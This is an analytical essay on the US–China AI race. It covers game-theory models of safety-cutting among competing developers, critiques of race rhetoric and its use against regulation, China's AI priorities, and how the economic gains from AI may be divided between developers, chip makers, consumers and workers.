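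Suppose two teams have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Both start at safety level *s*. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it, so it gains *εs*. But it wins half the time, and its AI is then *ε* more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = ½. Each team therefore accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster and expects a payoff of 0.25. If both had chosen total safety, each would still have won half the time, with an expected payoff of 0.5.

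The general solution is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
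| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and the importance of capability *μ* = 4, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

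Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of competitors using a different model. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers could therefore reduce the risk of an accident, but they would also concentrate power in fewer companies.

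More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities can make disaster more likely. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance is 90 percent, because the leader has to abandon nearly all its precautions to stay in front. Teams that don't know each other's capabilities can't react to a narrow lead in this way.

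But openness doesn't always make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states rather than teams. It finds that states compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, which lowers the risk, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover that they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. The American and Chinese models that outsiders can compare are only months apart, so publishing more precise scores could well make that race more dangerous.

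Under an agreement to slow down, each side needs a different kind of information, about whether the other is keeping its word. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to pace their work but can see each other's progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build by cheating before its rival responds, and the more tempting cheating becomes. Rivals of the leading companies already face such a delay, because those companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. Inspectors could shorten it, but if they reported how capable a model was, as well as whether its training had broken the rules, they might start the panic that Armstrong and colleagues describe. An inspection agreement would therefore have to let inspectors report violations while revealing as little as possible about capability.

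### The argument from abundance

So far the prize has been fixed. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the technologist Eric Drexler (2018) considers what happens if AI makes it enormous. Suppose two sides each have half a unit of resources. If the total grows by 50 percent and one side takes 90 percent of it, the other is left with 0.15 units, much less than it had before. If the total grows a thousandfold, even a side that gets only a tenth of it has 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

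Extra resources matter less to someone who already has plenty. Drexler represents this by measuring value as the logarithm of resources, so every doubling adds the same amount. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. On that scale, taking everything is only slightly better than taking a fair share, and trying to take everything may start a fight. Drexler concludes that each side's best plan is to aim for a division the others will accept as reasonably fair.

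Whether a rival prefers to share or race can depend on whether it values gains linearly or logarithmically. For example, two rivals might either share 1,000 units equally or race, in which case the winner gets 1,000 and the loser gets 1. If value is linear, sharing is worth 500 to each side and racing is worth 1,000*p* + (1 − *p*), where *p* is that side's chance of winning. A side then prefers to race if *p* is above about 50 percent. If value is measured in base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units are worth 3, 500 are worth about 2.7 and 1 is worth 0. Racing is then worth 3*p*, so a side prefers to race only if *p* is above about 90 percent.

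Now add a chance that racing ends in a catastrophe that leaves each side with 1 unit.

| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Chance of winning needed otherwise, linear value | Chance of winning needed otherwise, logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 53% | 95% |
| 10% | 55% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 62% | racing is never better |

If human extinction is worse than losing, as most people would say, racing is even harder to justify. With the catastrophe valued at −3 on the logarithmic scale, even a 5 percent risk of it makes racing worthwhile only for a side that is practically certain to win.

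Neither side can choose to share on its own, although the argument so far has assumed it can. Each can only hold back and hope that its rival does too. If both hold back, they share the gains, which is worth 2.7 to each. If only one races, it gets everything, worth 3, and the other gets 1 unit, worth 0. If both race on equal terms, each can expect 1.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both do better if they share than if they race. Abundance has made cheating much less tempting, but a side still gains 0.3 by racing when its rival holds back.

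A risk of catastrophe can remove the temptation to race. If racing has a 20 percent chance of ruining both sides, the payoff from racing alone falls from 3 to 2.4, below the 2.7 from sharing, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Each side would still need to be about 80 percent sure that the other will hold back before doing so itself. With linear value, the risk would have to exceed about 50 percent to remove the temptation. The argument from abundance is therefore much more persuasive to governments that already think the race is dangerous than to those that think it safe.

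The choice to race also depends on the loser getting only one unit. If the loser kept 100 units and there were no risk of catastrophe, a side would need only a 70 percent chance of winning to prefer racing. Abundance could easily raise the loser's payoff this way, since cheap AI services might make even the losing country rich. The winner-take-all view would then be less accurate, but countries would also have less reason to fear losing a race.

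### Gains compared with a rival's

Cooperation is harder when a government would accept being poorer if its rival became poorer still. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that optimists about international institutions had underestimated this problem. No world government protects states from one another, so a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. In a passage that the international relations scholar Lieshout quotes, Grieco wrote that a state will refuse, leave or limit a cooperative arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when it receives "large absolute gains" itself.

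In the stag hunt, suppose each side adds to its own score *k* times its lead over the other, or subtracts *k* times the other's lead. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, because neither side is ahead, but the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 3 + 2*k*. If *k* is more than ½, racing alone becomes the best outcome and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A country could therefore gain from a joint AI project and still stay out because its rival would gain too much.

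Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains matter most when there are only two states and they already face a prisoner's dilemma. With more states, a state that falls behind one partner can still move ahead of every other state. If a deal gives A 5 units, B 7 and C nothing, A falls 2 behind B but moves 5 ahead of C. If A refuses and B makes the deal with C instead, A falls behind both. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco answered that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realists' arguments.

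Both have a point about AI. Snidal's reply is convincing for countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which would lose ground to many others by staying out of a useful scheme. It is less convincing for the United States and China, because their contest to build the most advanced AI is close to a two-player game. Whichever country lost would find little consolation in being ahead of everyone else.

How much relative gains matter also depends on what a rival can do with them. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* draws on the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that concern about relative gains comes from the security environment and isn't a fixed trait of states. A government that feels safe from attack can worry less about a neighbour's faster growth. But the essay points out that anything two states divide between them, such as territory, is zero-sum even if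 the agreement brings other benefits. When China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border in 1993, goodwill may have followed, but India still got less land than it wanted.

Military power and status raise the same difficulty for the argument from abundance, because they depend on how a side compares with its rival. Suppose each side in the 1,000-unit example values the logarithm of its wealth plus *w* times its share of the two sides' military power, and power follows wealth. If *w* is 3, complete dominance is worth as much as a thousandfold rise in wealth, and a side prefers the race if its chance of winning is above about 70 percent, compared with 90 percent when military power is left out. If *w* is 10, the threshold is 59 percent. As *w* grows, the threshold approaches the 50 percent of the linear case, however large the prize.

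Drexler recognised the problem in a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The essay suggests that people may care less about their rank when everyone lives well, but it concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". It answers that defence can be made strong enough for one side's wealth not to threaten another's security, though it leaves the details to further work. If that is right, relative gains matter much less. If not, a state could be a thousand times richer and still be at its rival's mercy, which no amount of wealth would make up for.

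### What the models leave out

These models treat a state as one person with settled preferences. But governments change, and as Jervis pointed out, leaders cannot bind their successors to the policies they promise. Companies also have their own reasons to race, which may differ from their government's. In the models, everyone also knows all the options, but officials sometimes overlook one. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, but not what would happen if neither did.

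*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. On this view, states need to understand how to enforce agreements without a higher authority. The simple games are still useful for checking an argument, since they show which payoff it depends on, but they are much less useful for predicting what a particular government will do.

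*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The 338 online participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units. But each Unsafe choice increased the chance of a setback that would make a winner lose everything. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

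Whether players do better by holding back depends on the maximum risk. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who each stick to one choice and face a maximum risk of 60 percent get about 59 units each if both play Safe and 27 each if both play Unsafe. If only one plays Unsafe, that player gets 49 and the Safe player gets 5. The race is then a stag hunt, as it is with a 90 percent risk. With a 10 percent risk, an Unsafe player gets about 109 against a Safe rival and 61 against an Unsafe one, so Unsafe is better either way. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because two Safe players get only 59 each and would gain nothing by agreeing to hold back.

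People chose Unsafe often in all three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, but those findings are only suggestive because they didn't come from testing a prediction made in advance.

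The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. Between players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect in the paper's title was weaker. When both had just played Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only in the analysis that included players' first moves.

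The experiment has clear limits as a guide to AI. A setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody faced a shared catastrophe. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. And people playing online for small sums may behave quite differently from a government that believes its survival is at stake. Still, copying is what we would expect in a stag hunt, and it can spread caution as well as risk, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had played Safe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

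## What talk of a race does

In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so governments can change the outcome by what they say as well as by what they build. In the earlier example, a side had to be 50 percent sure that the other would hold back before it did the same, and about 83 percent sure once it saw being left behind as a catastrophe. A government that is 70 percent sure would therefore switch from holding back to racing if it came to see being left behind that way, even though its rival had done nothing new.

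Talk of a race makes losing sound worse and the rival sound less likely to hold back. The side that fears losing then feels justified in building faster and keeping its research secret. The rival sees the speed and secrecy but not the fear behind them, and concludes that the other side is racing. When the rival speeds up in response, the original claim that there was a race looks correct.

In a prisoner's dilemma, talk would make no difference, because each side races regardless of what it expects the other to do. What governments say therefore matters most when both already think AI is so dangerous that they prefer a mutual pause.

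### From a warning to an accusation

Race talk was already common in 2017, when, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Vladimir Putin said the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and China set itself the goal of leading the field by 2030. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race. They warned of cutting corners on safety and governance and of a greater risk of conflict, and looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) drew on their work to argue that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and dialogue less likely.

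That warning holds even if the race is real. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) makes a bolder claim. Rendall and colleagues quote its conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote another passage from the paper, which calls it "plausible" that AI could one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The supposed fiction is that China is trying to get there first. Evidence about China could therefore refute the paper's claim, but not the 2018 warning.

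### Race claims as an argument against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) documents how politicians and companies use talk of a race to oppose rules. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

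The argument is older than ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2017 case in which, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

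Abiri and Transformer record a wide range of requests that companies have attached to the same contest:

| Company | How it described the contest | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | China's Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Voluntary partnership with Washington instead of a "patchwork" of rules |
| Google | "Policy decisions will determine the outcome" | Federal law to override state laws on frontier models |
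| Anthropic | China could overtake the US economically and militarily | Tighter chip controls, fewer barriers to deployment, and federal capacity to assess powerful models |
| Nvidia | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Looser chip controls |
| Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | More Pentagon spending on AI |

Anthropic and Nvidia both spoke of a race but wanted opposite policies on chips, so the premise of a race tells us little by itself about which policies a company will support. Each company adds its own idea of what winning means. Anthropic's request for federal assessments also shows that people can use talk of a race to argue for oversight.

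Abiri's quotations show that people use the argument, but not that it changes policy. Companies that dislike a rule would presumably oppose it on other grounds if China were not competing. In the more useful part of the article, Abiri takes the race for granted and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. It would help only if the lead lasted, the rules really slowed innovation, and the gain in security outweighed the added danger. Abiri thinks all three assumptions fail. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safeguards might soon disappear. A supporter of racing could answer that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI research were accelerating sharply.

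Abiri finds a similar pattern in China. A draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI would have required blanket licensing. Regulators dropped that requirement but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content controls. Some scholars connect such leniency to competition with the West. Abiri admits that the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial, because officials there deliberate in private.

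### The missile gap and the German bomb

Governments have been wrong about races before. Belfield and Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two American military programmes that began out of fear of a rival.

In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate counted four Soviet missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Army and Navy had doubted the Soviet lead, but their dissent had little influence, and the true figures stayed secret for years. The American build-up sped up the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

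The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His advisers expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the workers and materials. The Manhattan Project continued, and in 1944 it used 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product. It also helped another rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies stole its secrets.

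Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to start, given how little they knew in 1942. Better intelligence could have shown that the German effort had stalled. They see a similar danger in AI, where progress is easy to fake. They quote the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could spend heavily trying to match a rival's capabilities, which may not be achievable at all.

These cases show that a mistaken fear can speed up the development of a weapon. They are weaker evidence that one side's fear makes the other side race, since Germany did not restart its programme in response to the American one. An article in War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies of arms races, which grew out of concern that the "action-reaction" model had misdirected American policy. If states arm mainly for their own reasons, American talk of a race will affect China less than critics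 of such talk fear.

Belfield and Ruhl looked for mistaken races, and they accept that some military sprints are justified. Their 2022 reassurance about AI is also dated. They saw no need to panic about China because the United States and its allies dominated chips, talent and the most influential research. America still leads, but the best Chinese open-weight models are now only months behind.

### What China is racing for

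US administrations have disagreed about what it means to win the AI race. Officials under President Biden worried that China might reach AGI first. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". China could be competing hard to get the world to use its technology while showing little interest in reaching AGI first.

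China's main policy documents fit that description. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry and help with economic and demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, as a large state AGI project would require. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found no sign of such a project and reported that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. A Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo also said AGI was not driving Party policy or private investment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*.

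Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies have much less money to do it with. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

But low spending doesn't show that a country has chosen not to race, because it may be unable to afford to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese developers have too few advanced chips and too little capital for it to make sense to bet everything on larger models. With more of both, they might choose differently. China's leaders also talk about AI in competitive terms. Abiri quotes President Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology" and urging officials to master high-end chips.

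Much of the case against an AGI race also comes from one group of researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the research behind Transformer's article. Rendall and colleagues agree that China isn't obviously racing, but they rely partly on the same work. In their notes, they also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. They add that Washington has raced inconsistently too, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions.

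There is good evidence that Beijing's policy puts adoption first. The evidence is much weaker on what Chinese companies would do if they had enough chips, and on what the government may have decided in secret. If the race is about whose technology the world uses, China is clearly taking part.

### The rivalry without the word

Many analysts would say the rivalry is real whatever people call it. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, calls the US–Chinese contest "the defining technological rivalry of a generation". Zhang (2026) describes it in practical terms, as a struggle over chips, models, supply chains and standards. In late April 2026, for example, US regulators tightened restrictions on electronics-testing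 laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Beijing protested.

Dropping the word "race" would not lift those restrictions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that competition between the two countries is inevitable for now. But they object to the belief that one side will take everything, which makes cooperation on safety look like a concession.

It is hard to separate the effects of talking about a race from the effects of policy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which US controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. China would have reason to do that even if American officials never mentioned a race. But fear of losing a race helped produce the controls, so talk can also have an effect through policy.

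Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the US AI Action Plan came out. Sacks reports that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the effect that critics of race talk predict, although the evidence is one person's account.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports on a simulation with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Both teams believed reaching AGI first would bring them enormous power. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The exercise shows how quickly people can escalate once they hold that belief. The organisers would have needed other teams who believed the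 gains would spread to measure how much the belief mattered.

### Does the framing move the public?

A survey experiment could test how describing AI as a race affects the policies ordinary voters support. Researchers would describe AI as a race to one randomly chosen group and as a shared project to another, then ask both groups which policies they supported. The difference between the groups' answers would be the effect of the framing.

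*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a related design. Respondents compare pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differ in whether they aim at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies are responsible, and whether the rules are national or international. The results can show whether people prefer international rules and how much that preference depends on the area. But all respondents read the same neutral introduction, so the experiment can't measure the effect of race framing.

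Stone's *International AI Narratives Research* analysed 300,000 words about AI from politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, the UK and the US. The four dominant frames were war, building, a journey, and a journey described as a race. People hear a good deal about a race, but a word count can't show whether this changes their minds. Race talk may matter more through its influence on a few hundred officials and executives, whom a public survey would miss.

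### Who gains from talk of sharing

Talk of shared benefit deserves the same suspicion. Nvidia's call for America to share its technology with the world is also a request to sell more chips. China's support for open models brings it soft power and goodwill, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note, and gives Chinese developers an advantage when projects around the world build on their work. At the UN Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing others' technological development. The complaint appeals to fairness, but China also has an interest in ending export controls.

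A single plan can include both racing to build AI and sharing its benefits. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will "decisively win". The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepted limits on the technology and safety rules. Dario Amodei has described a similar bargain, in which authoritarian countries would gain access to AI's economic benefits by becoming liberal democracies.

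A self-interested offer can still have value, just as a self-interested warning about China can be true. What the speaker gives up, and when, shows more about an offer's value than the speaker's motives do. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back from the people who have downloaded them, although it can keep its next model private. Aschenbrenner's offer would come only after China had lost its bargaining power, when nothing would force Washington to keep its side of the deal.

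## Who receives the gains if nothing is agreed

If nobody offers to share the gains from AI, or nobody keeps that promise, markets will determine who receives them. Suppose a new model can do an accountant's routine work. Its developer charges for it and pays for the chips it runs on. Accounting firms save money, which they may keep or pass on to clients. Some accountants earn more and others lose their jobs, many of them in countries without AI companies.

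### What innovators have kept in the past

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how the gains from innovation were divided before AI. An innovation usually lets a producer make something for less. The innovator keeps the whole saving as extra profit if the price stays the same, and customers get all of it if the price falls as much as the cost. Using data on US non-farm business between 1948 and 2001, Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations and that nearly all the rest went to consumers.

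That figure is low because innovators captured only about 7 percent of the value at first, and competition then reduced their extra profits by about 20 percent a year. For example, suppose a new machine cuts the cost of making a chair from $100 to $80. Society saves $20 per chair every year, while the innovator gains $1.40 per chair in the first year, $1.12 in the second and about 90 cents in the third.

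In a simplified version of the calculation, the innovator captures a share *a* of the gains at first and loses a fraction *f* of its profit each year, and later profits are discounted at an annual rate *r*. Its overall share is then *a* × *r* ÷ (*r* + *f*). With *r* at 9 percent, Nordhaus's estimates of 7 percent for *a* and 20 percent for *f* give 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ 0.29, or about 2.2 percent. AI developers might start with a much larger share, but their overall share depends mostly on how long that initial share lasts.

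| Share captured at first | Profit lost each year | Share kept overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Nordhaus) | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 2% | 41% |

A developer that initially captures half the value of a new capability ends up with less than 5 percent if rivals copy it quickly. If nobody can copy it, the developer keeps a large part of the gains, as the winner-take-all view predicts.

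Even 2.2 percent of the gains from AI could be a lot of money. US output is about $33 trillion a year, so if AI raised it by a tenth, 2.2 percent of the gain would be about $73 billion a year. A developer can also release a better model before the profits from the last one run out. Nordhaus's estimate doesn't show how the other 98 percent is divided between rich and poor. Lower prices help only people with money to spend, and in the period he studied most people got that money by working.

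### How quickly a capability becomes cheap

So far, AI capabilities have become cheap very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

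The cost of a capability falls by 66 percent a quarter when it is new and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for being the first to offer something, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Profits erode as Nordhaus measured, but much faster.

Other estimates vary widely depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another study it cites, the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on a harder one. All of these declines are fast by the standards of other technologies.

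Readers of the article by Roodman and Bye raised two good objections. One was that a business also pays for failed attempts, for checking and for the person who approves the result, and these costs are probably falling much more slowly. The other was that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors are subsidizing the low prices, which could rise once they want a profit.

Open-weight models limit what developers can charge, because the best of them are only months behind the leading proprietary models. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A company would therefore struggle to keep charging a high price for the same capability.

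Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks people exaggerate this threat to the leading companies, because their costs at each level of performance are falling too. Lower prices don't have to reduce profits. If a developer's cost per answer and its price both fall by 90 percent, its profit margin is unchanged, and it may sell far more answers. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

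### Chips and the companies that use AI

Much of what customers pay an AI developer goes to the companies that supply its computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

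Chip makers can keep more of the gain when AI developers compete. Developers selling similar models have to cut their prices, while also bidding against one another for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and are still in short supply. Nvidia reported a net profit of about $73 billion on revenue of about $130 billion for the year to January 2025, or 56 cents for every dollar of sales. Competition could reduce Nvidia's profit margin too. Broadcom helps to make rival chips, and the computing power of those it shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

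Compute is also concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but a gap that large is hard to close with better software. A country that hosts a data centre gains some construction work and tax revenue, while the profits go to the owners of the site and the chips, who may live elsewhere.

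Companies that use AI gain most when their competitors can't get it. If every accounting firm can buy the same cheap model, the firms will compete on price and their clients will get most of the saving. If one large firm has a better model to itself, it can charge slightly less than the others and keep the rest of the saving.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a July speech that competition could make AI a cheap commodity whose gains were widely shared across the economy (Federal Reserve, 2026). In November he warned that the gains could instead go to the owners of, and investors in, a handful of winning companies (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). Much depends on whether small businesses can get the technology and use it to grow. Falling prices favour widely shared gains, at least for models that are a year or so old. The outcome for the newest models is harder to predict,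 because a company can reserve its best one for itself or a few partners.

### Workers' share of income

American workers are receiving the smallest share of income on record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses the standard measure, labour's share of what businesses produce. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year that this share is below half since records began in 1929.

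AI can't have caused most of this fall. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the business measure stood at 63.9 percent in early 2000. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54 and 57 percent by the 2010s. So the measure had already fallen by at least 6 of the 11 percentage points before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, from 53.7 to 52.8 percent in a single quarter, but one quarter is too short to separate its effect from everything else that affects profits.

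Total pay can rise even when labour's share of national income falls. If national income grows by 4 percent in a year while labour's share falls from 52 to 51 percent, total pay rises by about 2 percent. But income from profits and other capital rises by about 6 percent, so people who own company shares pull further ahead of people who don't.

In July Barr found little evidence that AI was displacing workers across the economy, though it may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, describes how AI could hurt workers without taking their jobs. Money spent on data centres isn't available for building houses and factories, which employs many more people per dollar. Demand for labour then grows more slowly, and so do wages. Krugman expects this rather than mass unemployment, and thinks real wages could conceivably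 fall.

This effect could fade when the building boom ends, or when AI makes the rest of the economy productive enough to pay for more houses and factories. The larger worry is what happens if AI can eventually do nearly all the work people do now.

### If machines could do every job

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the best-known argument that capital would then take almost everything. They explain that production has always required both capital and labour. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when owners accumulate more hammers, each hammer earns less and the workers who can use them earn more. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20 and 40 percent. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit. Owners could keep adding robots, and their share of income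 would rise towards 100 percent.

This argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and companies respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. In the standard model, when capital per worker grows by a factor *g*, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's is multiplied by *g* raised to the power (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity. The table starts with capital receiving 40 percent of income.

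| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share after capital per worker grows 10-fold | After it grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27% | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 51% | 73% |
| 2 | 68% | 95% |

Most estimates of the past elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1, which is why accumulating capital hasn't displaced workers so far. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found robust evidence that capital in the United States does not easily replace labour. They expect advanced AI to push the elasticity above 1.

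Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds that plausible but argues that labour's share could fall a long way without reaching zero. Capital's share could rise to 60 or 70 percent of income and then stop. It would reach 100 percent only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever. Fast progress makes 100 percent harder to reach, because new machines make old ones obsolete. If investors want a 5 percent return, a robot that loses 10 percent of its value each year must earn 15 percent of its price annually to be worth buying. If a better model halves the robot's value within a year, the robot must earn 55 percent.

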